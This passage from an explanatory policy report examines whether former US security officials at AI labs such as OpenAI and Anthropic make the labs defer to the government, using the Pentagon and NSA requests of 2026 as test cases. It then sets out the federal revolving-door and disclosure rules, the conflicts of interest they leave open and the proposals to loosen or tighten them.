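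| Anthropic | Council of eleven former officials, one of whom is also a trustee | Dropped most restrictions but refused to drop two | Agreed to government safety testing in 2024; reportedly paused cryptography research in October 2026 |
| Google | None known | Agreed to classified work in May 2026 | Reportedly paused cryptography research in November 2026 |
| Meta | Former deputy national security adviser is president | Opened its Llama models to the US military in November 2024; absent from the Pentagon's May 2026 list | Not known; anyone can download the models whose weights it has published |
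| SpaceX's AI business | None known | Accepted all lawful uses in February 2026; agreed to classified work in May | Not known |

Of the five labs, Anthropic has the most former officials, and it is the only one known to have refused a direct demand from the Pentagon. This is not what we would expect if security ties made labs defer to the government.

Labs clearly did not need a former security official with a board vote to accept military terms. A supporter of the state-influence explanation could argue that board members matter because they vote, even if advisers don't. OpenAI, with Nakasone on its board, accepted the Pentagon's wording, while Anthropic, with no former security official on its board, did not. But Google and SpaceX also accepted military terms, apparently without anyone like Nakasone. Amazon, which had put another former NSA director on its board, signed up for classified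 work in May 2026, on the same day as the chipmaker Nvidia.

The order of events also counts against the state-influence explanation. Meta opened its Llama models to the military in November 2024, five months before Dina Powell McCormick joined its board. OpenAI's policy change also came five months before Nakasone's arrival. Anthropic announced in June 2024 that some government customers could use Claude in ways its ordinary policy forbade, a year before Richard Fontaine became a trustee. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025.

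None of the four companies had a former security official on its board when it relaxed its rules, and three later brought one into a prominent position. They seem to have decided to do military work and then recruited people who could help with it, as the access explanation predicts.

However, Jason Matheny, who had run a research agency for the intelligence services, left Anthropic's trust about six months before the company announced its exceptions, and Hurd left OpenAI's board about six months before its rewrite. Either man could have argued for government work before he left. But Matheny never had a vote on Anthropic's policies, and if Hurd persuaded OpenAI, the company took half a year to act on his advice.

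### The NSA asks the labs to stop

The NSA's dealings with the labs in 2026 allow a more direct comparison, because it made a similar request of at least three companies.

The NSA has become much more involved in testing AI models before release. In August its deputy director said it wanted access to "all" of them under a voluntary government programme but did not name the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the agency sometimes slowed unreleased models and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

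Over the summer and autumn, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research.

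On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, in which the two companies reported that their researchers, working independently, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. They said they had promptly told the government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

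The statement does not announce a pause. It argues against slowing legitimate research because adversaries could make the same discoveries, and it points out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, interpreted this as pushback against limits on American companies. The statement could easily look like a joint refusal by two labs with quite different security ties.

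Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November.

VandeHei wrote on the same weekend that it was unclear whether all the labs had complied. The Reuters account is more specific and probably right, though none of the three companies has publicly confirmed it. The pause may also have been partial. Anthropic published papers on a different kind of cryptography at the end of November, possibly because it had finished that work earlier.

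If all three labs did pause, the pattern does not match their security ties. Google complied even though it has no known former security official in a comparable role. Anthropic complied even though the Pentagon, which the NSA belongs to, was still calling it a supply-chain risk. There is no sign that OpenAI stopped sooner or more completely because a former NSA director sat on its board.

Comparing Anthropic's responses to two government requests is more informative than comparing labs. In February it refused the defence secretary, and in October it apparently did what the NSA asked. Fontaine was a trustee both times, and the company had reported no change to its council, so something other than these ties must explain the different responses.

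Hegseth wanted permission to use Claude in ways that Anthropic had publicly opposed, whereas the NSA wanted the company to hold back dangerous knowledge for a while, which Anthropic already believed labs should sometimes do. Agreeing to the NSA's request meant losing research time but not abandoning a principle. The NSA could also make its request in private, so neither side faced public embarrassment.

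One of the Reuters sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Researchers at the companies were frustrated. Giving up something valuable because a security agency asks is what the state-influence explanation predicts, but that explanation also requires a former official to have carried or supported the request. No such person has appeared in the reporting. The labs took their findings to the government themselves, so the NSA already had contacts at the labs.

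Former officials may have helped in less visible ways. Dave Luber, an NSA veteran on Anthropic's council, could have told executives whether the agency's fears were reasonable. Altman may have heard something similar from Nakasone. On 6 December, the day after the joint statement, Altman was more deferential to the government than the statement his company had signed. Geo News quoted him as saying on a podcast that encryption was a special case, and that who saw such work, and when, was a decision "that the government correctly has decided they get to make".

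The NSA has also shared proposed rules with the labs that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the effort was bound to fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

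A rule requiring security clearances for some AI research would give the government far more power over the labs than any director has. Officials could decide which researchers could work on a subject, and could later revoke an individual's permission. Many of the labs' researchers are foreign, so the companies would have to seek exemptions or give the work to Americans. Former officials who understand the clearance system would become more useful to the labs, which might well hire more of them. If they did, security ties and deference to the government would increase together, but the rule would have caused both.

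### Why the comparison cannot prove cause

With only five companies, even a perfect match between ties and deference would be weak evidence. Suppose that two of the five had a powerful former official and that two deferred more than the rest. There are ten ways to choose two companies out of five, so they would be the same two by chance one time in ten. The real comparison is harder, because there is no agreed way to weigh Nakasone's vote against eleven advisers.

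The labs also chose their own security ties, and a lab that wants defence work has reasons both to hire a general and to accept the military's terms. No rule like China's Rule 18 has forced American labs to give up their former officials, so researchers cannot separate the effect of the ties from the effect of wanting defence work.

How much a company depends on the government matters too. SpaceX launches military satellites, so a dispute over its AI could endanger a much larger business. Google sells cloud computing to the Pentagon. Anthropic has mostly private customers and could survive without military contracts. These differences might explain which companies accepted the Pentagon's terms, even if former officials had no influence on the decisions.

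Comparing these companies also largely means comparing their leaders, who may follow or ignore a retired general's advice. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman led their companies' talks with the Pentagon, Elon Musk controls SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta.

Most of the discussions that would settle the question took place in private. When a lab releases a model late, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA asked for the delay, a board committee insisted on it or the engineers needed more time. The SSC's requests for delays became public through a lawsuit, but no court has yet questioned Nakasone about what he told the board.

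## What rules apply when an official moves to a lab?

American law allowed Paul Nakasone to join OpenAI's board four months after he left the NSA, and would probably have allowed him to join the day after he left. It mainly restricts contact with former colleagues. For a set cooling-off period, former senior officials may not lobby those colleagues on behalf of a new employer, though they may usually advise that employer without limit.

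If former officials mainly give the labs access to the government, the law blocks the most direct kind of access just when their contacts are most recent. If they mainly carry the government's wishes into the labs, the law does almost nothing, because Congress wrote it to stop companies from influencing the government. An NSA official may call Nakasone and ask for a favour at OpenAI. In his first years out of office, Nakasone would have risked breaking the law only if he had used the call to ask for something on OpenAI's behalf.

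### Who may not call whom

The main law is section 207 of the federal criminal code (title 18 of the U.S. Code), *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*. Its principal bans cover any communication with the government that a former official makes on someone else's behalf with the intent to influence a decision. A violation can bring a year in prison, or five if it was wilful.

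One ban lasts for life but applies only to matters that involved specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation, and that the official worked on "personally and substantially". A general who helped negotiate a contract with a lab could never lobby the government about that contract, but once the other bans had run out, he could lobby about a new one or about military AI policy in general. A similar ban lasts two years and covers specific matters that were pending under the official's responsibility in his final year in government, even if he never looked at them.

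Senior officials, including all generals and admirals, are also banned for one year from asking their old agency for official action on any subject. For this purpose, the Office of Government Ethics treats some parts of the Pentagon, such as the Army and the NSA, as separate agencies. But for officials on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top political appointees, the ban covers the whole department. People who advised the government part-time, for fewer than 60 days in their last year, are exempt from the one-year ban.

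Former senators may not lobby either house of Congress for two years. Jon Tester's term ended on 3 January 2025, so he could not legally have asked his former colleagues to help Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon, and he can't do so until January 2027. Roy Blunt left the Senate two years before Tester, so he could have asked them. Dave Luber retired from the NSA in 2025 and was probably still subject to the one-year ban when the agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model the following April. Under that ban, he could have told Anthropic's staff whom to call but could not have made the call himself.

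That distinction applies throughout section 207. A former official may draft a company's proposal, help its executives rehearse and explain what a particular general cares about, as long as the company does not present the message as coming from him. The law also exempts people who provide purely scientific or technological information under procedures the agency accepts, which could be useful to an AI lab.

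### The extra rules for the Pentagon

In December 2017 Congress added a stricter rule for the Defense Department. Section 1045 of the 2018 defence authorisation act bars three- and four-star officers, and civilians of equivalent rank, from lobbying the department for two years, and one- and two-star officers for one year. According to Inside Political Law (2018), a law firm's blog, the ban covers the whole Pentagon, not just the part where the person worked, but they can still lobby Congress.

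Section 1045 is broader than the one-year ban in some ways and narrower in others. It takes its definitions from the law on registering lobbyists, so it covers contact only with certain officials, mainly political appointees, generals and admirals. A retired general whose one-year ban has ended may therefore pitch a product to a colonel but not to a serving general.

The law also restricts some work behind the scenes. *DoDI 1000.32* (2020), the Department of Defense instruction that interprets it, bars former officials from contacting senior people inside the Pentagon. For senior officials elsewhere in the executive branch, it bars both contact and "other lobbying activities" on Pentagon matters. Those activities include research and preparation for someone else's meeting. So a recently retired general may help a lab's chief executive prepare to meet the defence secretary, but not to discuss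 the same contract at the White House.

*Effects of Certain Ethics Requirements on DOD Hiring, Retention, and Operations* (Levine, Barna and colleagues, 2024) found section 1045 the most troublesome of the four Pentagon ethics laws it reviewed for Congress. To know whether a conversation is legal, a former official has to check the other person's type of appointment, then four categories of subject and nineteen exceptions. Many interviewees had gone back to the Pentagon's ethics lawyers repeatedly for advice. A former official might avoid talking to anyone out of caution, or carelessly break the law without knowing it.

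### Before the official leaves

Other rules apply while the official is still in government. Section 208 of the criminal code bars officials from working on matters that affect a company they are negotiating with for a job. Senior officials who file public financial disclosures must also tell their ethics office within three business days of starting these talks. Darleen Druyun, an Air Force official, went to prison for nine months after she agreed to pay Boeing an inflated price while arranging a job there.

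Procurement integrity rules forbid current and former officials to disclose bids or the government's evaluations of them before the government awards the contract. An official who hears from a bidder about a job while working on the purchase must report the approach, then either reject it or stop working on the purchase.

Procurement integrity rules are the only ones discussed here that can stop a person from taking the job at all. Someone who ran or decided a purchase worth more than $10 million may not accept pay from the winning company for a year, whether as an employee, director or consultant. The labs' prototype agreements with the Pentagon are exempt from many procurement regulations, but Congress specifically made the integrity rules apply to them. An official who had chosen OpenAI for its $200 million agreement would probably have had to wait a year before accepting pay from the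 company. Nakasone had left office well over a year before the award, which a different part of the Pentagon made.

### Two moves by the calendar

The table shows how the bans on contact apply to Nakasone and Dan Driscoll, the former Army secretary. The dates are correct only if each man's service formally ended in the month he left his post.

| Restriction | Nakasone, left February 2024 | Driscoll, left September 2026 |
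| --- | --- | --- |
| Lobbying on specific matters he worked on himself | For life | For life |
| Lobbying on specific matters under his responsibility in his last year | Until February 2026 | Until September 2028 |
| Asking his old agency for official action | Until February 2025, for the parts of the Pentagon where he served | Until September 2027, for the whole Pentagon |
| Lobbying under section 1045 | Until February 2026 | Until September 2028 |
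| Helping a foreign government to influence US decisions | Until February 2025 | Until September 2027 |

From his first day on OpenAI's board, Nakasone could attend meetings, vote on military contracts and advise on security. When OpenAI won its Pentagon contract in June 2025, the one-year ban had expired but section 1045 still applied, so he could not lawfully have helped win the contract by lobbying the Pentagon's senior leaders. He could have helped by telling OpenAI what those leaders wanted or by letting the company benefit from his reputation.

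OpenAI agreed on 27 February 2026 to work on classified networks, close to the end of Nakasone's two-year bans. He handed over his command on 2 February 2024, but the bans start only when an officer formally leaves, and officers often take accumulated leave first. The bans may therefore have ended three weeks before the deal or still have been in force. There is no sign that Nakasone contacted the Pentagon about the agreement, though the timing looks suggestive. Sam Altman negotiated it quickly after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Nakasone's public remarks about Anthropic on 2 March were legal even if the bans still applied, because they do not cover speeches at conferences.

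Driscoll faces tighter limits because he left recently and was a political appointee. As the Army's civilian head, he almost certainly falls under the two-year version of section 1045, which bars him until September 2027 from asking anyone at the Pentagon, from a general to a junior contracting officer, for official action on OpenAI's behalf. Nitzberg noted that he also served as acting director of the ATF. If he still held that post in his last year in government, the one-year ban also covers his former colleagues there.

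The two-year ban on matters under his responsibility is also very broad for him, because an Army secretary is responsible for everything the Army does. It covers every contract the Army had pending with a specific company in his final year. It would not cover a new Army purchase that began after he left, but the other bans would.

He can still teach OpenAI's engineers what soldiers need, tell its sales staff which Army offices have money, and lobby Congress about the defence budget. He can also talk to allied governments about their own use of AI, which matters because his job, according to Rogelberg, focuses on how AI can responsibly improve security in the United States and among its allies. But until September 2027 he is not allowed to advise an allied government on how to influence a decision in Washington. If Japan's defence ministry wanted American permission to use an OpenAI model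 on a shared system, someone else would have to advise the ministry on how to get it.

OpenAI has therefore given Driscoll a job that avoids the restrictions, perhaps deliberately. It is unclear when he and the company began discussing it. If they began before he left, he would have had to notify the Army's ethics officials and keep out of matters affecting OpenAI. The Army had dealings with the company during his tenure. In June 2025 it made Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, a lieutenant colonel in its reserve. Nobody has accused Driscoll of breaking a rule.

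### What the companies have to disclose

Companies' own conflict-of-interest rules are mainly about money. A director with a personal financial stake in a deal should tell the board and normally leaves the vote to the others. Delaware law makes it much harder for shareholders to challenge a deal approved this way. A director who merely used to run the agency on the other side of the deal has no such stake, so he can usually vote.

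Stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. A director generally doesn't count as independent if he worked for the company in the past three years, or if it paid him more than $120,000 in a year on top of his board fees. The tests don't cover ties to the government, so a retired general with a military pension, a security clearance and weekly calls from the NSA could still qualify as independent.

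Anthropic has had to follow the rules for public companies since November 2026. It must tell shareholders each year what it pays its directors, what jobs they have held in the past five years and which other public companies' boards they sit on. It generally doesn't have to publish the same details about outside advisers, or even say who they are. Anthropic chose to name all eleven members of its advisory council, but did not mention pay at the time.

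OpenAI has no listed shares, so it has to disclose less than a listed company does. The OpenAI Foundation, as an American charity, must report its directors' pay, including pay from related companies, on an annual tax return that anyone can read. Nakasone's pay should therefore become public, though such returns often appear a year or more late. Driscoll is not a director, so his pay may never be disclosed.

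These rules require the most disclosure about voting board members, which makes sense if formal power is what matters. But most of the labs' former security officials are advisers, whose outside jobs are the hardest to track.

Some members of Anthropic's council held private-sector jobs when they joined. According to Intelligence Community News, Patrick Shanahan was running Spirit AeroSystems, which makes aircraft parts, and sat on the boards of Leidos and of CAE, a Canadian company that trains military and civilian pilots. Blunt was on the board of Nightwing, a cybersecurity company that works for the intelligence agencies, and held a post at HB Strategies, a lobbying and consulting firm. Josh Hodges worked for VEON, an international telecoms group.

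The members' other jobs are part of what makes them useful. But a director of Leidos owes the company loyalty, while an adviser to Anthropic probably owes it little more than confidentiality. If Shanahan still had both roles when Pete Hegseth told military contractors to drop Anthropic, Leidos needed him to think about how to comply while Anthropic needed advice on how to resist. He would then have had good reason to recuse himself from the subject at one company or both, but neither has said whether he did.

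### Richard Fontaine's three roles

Richard Fontaine is both a trustee and a council member at Anthropic. He also runs the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that publishes research on AI and defence and tries to influence policy on both.

Anthropic says its trustees have no financial stake in the company, so Fontaine would not profit if the Pentagon spent more on Claude. But his roles as trustee and council member could still conflict. If the council recommended a large intelligence contract and some directors opposed it, Fontaine might have to decide, as a trustee, whether to keep directors who had rejected advice he helped to give. Anthropic has not publicly explained when he would step aside from a decision.

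Fontaine's think tank, CNAS, raises a different problem. On 10 March 2026, while he was its chief executive and a trustee of Anthropic, CNAS held a discussion of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which the government had punished. Paul Scharre, who works directly under Fontaine, called the government's response "totally inappropriate" and an act of "retribution". Jack Shanahan, a retired general and CNAS fellow (not the Patrick Shanahan on Anthropic's council), called it short-sighted. The moderator, Vivek Chilukuri, also worked at CNAS.

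Broadband Breakfast, which covered the event, did not mention Fontaine's position at Anthropic. The speakers may well have mentioned it, and his trusteeship was public knowledge. A conflict of interest is not needed to explain what they said, since Michael Hayden and many others with no known tie to Anthropic said much the same. But an audience member who did not know about Fontaine's position would have wanted to, and disclosing it would have taken only one sentence.

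CNAS says it keeps sole control over its research and events, takes no institutional positions on policy and does not lobby. It publishes a list of its donors, which have included weapons makers and large technology companies. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for some of CNAS's AI research, got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. It is unclear whether Anthropic has given CNAS anything directly.

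None of this shows that CNAS shades its research to suit Anthropic. Its donors have competing interests, and the weapons makers among them would gain little from a lab that limits what the military can do with its models. But the disclosure rules are weaker for Fontaine than they would be if he sat on the board. If he were an independent director of a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, the company would have to disclose any annual donation to CNAS above $1 million or 2 per cent of the think tank's revenue, whichever was larger. The exchange has no such rule for trustees who elect directors, presumably because hardly any companies have them.

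### Should the rules be looser or stricter?

In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to limit section 1045's two-year ban to the part of the department where a person had worked, and to remove the restriction on preparatory work, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more*. Congress had rejected a similar request in 2020. If it agreed this time and the change covered people who had already left, Driscoll could start lobbying the leaders of the Navy and the Air Force in September 2027, a year earlier than the current rules allow.

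According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the Pentagon cited an independent report in arguing that the current law could have an "adverse effect" on recruitment and retention. The wording matches the study by Levine and colleagues, but their findings were more mixed than the Pentagon's summary. They compared how long senior officers and civilians stayed before and after the rules changed, and found no consistent effect. This result is not conclusive because the military has a fixed number of senior posts, so if the best generals left early, others would fill their places and the totals would look the same.

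Levine and colleagues' interviews with 38 current and former officials and 12 ethics officials gave more support to the Pentagon. They provided fairly strong evidence that the rules put off civilians with specialised skills, but only weak evidence that some officers retired with two stars to avoid the longer ban that comes with a third. However, current and former officials have an interest in being able to take well-paid jobs, and the Pentagon's own ethics office commissioned the work, as Congress had required.

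Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, which publishes Responsible Statecraft, called the Pentagon's reasoning a "cop-out". He said former officials already get around cooling-off periods by "consulting" for clients who then contact the government themselves. The campaign group Public Citizen wants Congress to extend the law to strategic consulting and business development. That change would come close to banning Driscoll's work for OpenAI.

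The present restriction on behind-the-scenes work is hard to defend, since it covers a meeting at the White House but not one at the Pentagon. Yet if Congress removed it, former officials could plan every detail of a lobbying campaign and have someone else do the talking. Joe Biden took a middle course, with an order requiring his appointees to pledge that for a year they would not materially help with contacts they could not lawfully make themselves. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

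The Pentagon's request may fail again. The watchdog group POGO reported in September that the House had passed its version of the annual defence bill by 216 votes to 212, while the Senate had failed to bring its version to the floor. The two chambers were about to negotiate a final text, and it is unclear whether it will loosen section 1045.

Other proposals would tighten the rules. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2023 included a ban on "giant" defence contractors hiring senior officials. The ban would probably not cover the labs, because their known Pentagon income is tiny. In August 2025, Representative Cory Mills, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, proposed a longer contact ban for senior defence leaders.

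A longer ban on contact with the Pentagon seems better targeted than a ban on hiring. A former official's knowledge of how the Pentagon works stays useful for years, but his friends there leave. The research on lobbyists found that their revenue fell by about a quarter when the senator they knew left office. Extending the contact ban by two or three years would therefore remove much of the value of a general's contacts while still letting a lab use his expertise.

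The usual objection to stricter rules, that they would deprive the government of useful help, is more convincing for a small drone company than for OpenAI. People interviewed by Levine and colleagues said that many companies new to defence could never enter the market without former officials to guide them, whereas the big contractors would manage. Frontier labs are new to defence, but they aren't struggling to get in, since the Pentagon sought them out. The objection is also weaker against a ban on contact, which would still let the former official guide the company.

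Public registers would not restrict anyone's work. The Pentagon already keeps a database of the ethics advice it gives to departing officials who expect to work for contractors, and POGO, which published *Defense Lobbying Ban Might Drain the Pentagon Swamp*, has pressed the Pentagon to make it public. Labs could also publish a list of their paid advisers, including each person's outside jobs, pay and subjects of advice. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would have required certain officials and advisory contractors to disclose their outside interests, including those held through intermediaries. It would have covered people who work for the government, so it might have applied to someone like Paul Christiano, who serves OpenAI and a federal agency at once, but not to most of the labs' advisers.

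The strongest argument against a register of each lab's advisers is that an angry president could use it to decide where to apply pressure. When Trump turned on Chris Krebs, he also ordered the suspension of clearances held by Krebs's colleagues at SentinelOne. A complete register would help journalists find conflicts of interest, but some advisers might decide that the work was not worth the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic already announce their best-known recruits, so the extra danger would fall mostly on people whose names are not yet public.

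Registers and longer bans would not reveal requests that an agency makes to a director. Without waiting for Congress, labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic could require their directors, trustees and advisers to report any such request to the whole board. A director could not always share the classified details, but could at least report that an agency had made a request.
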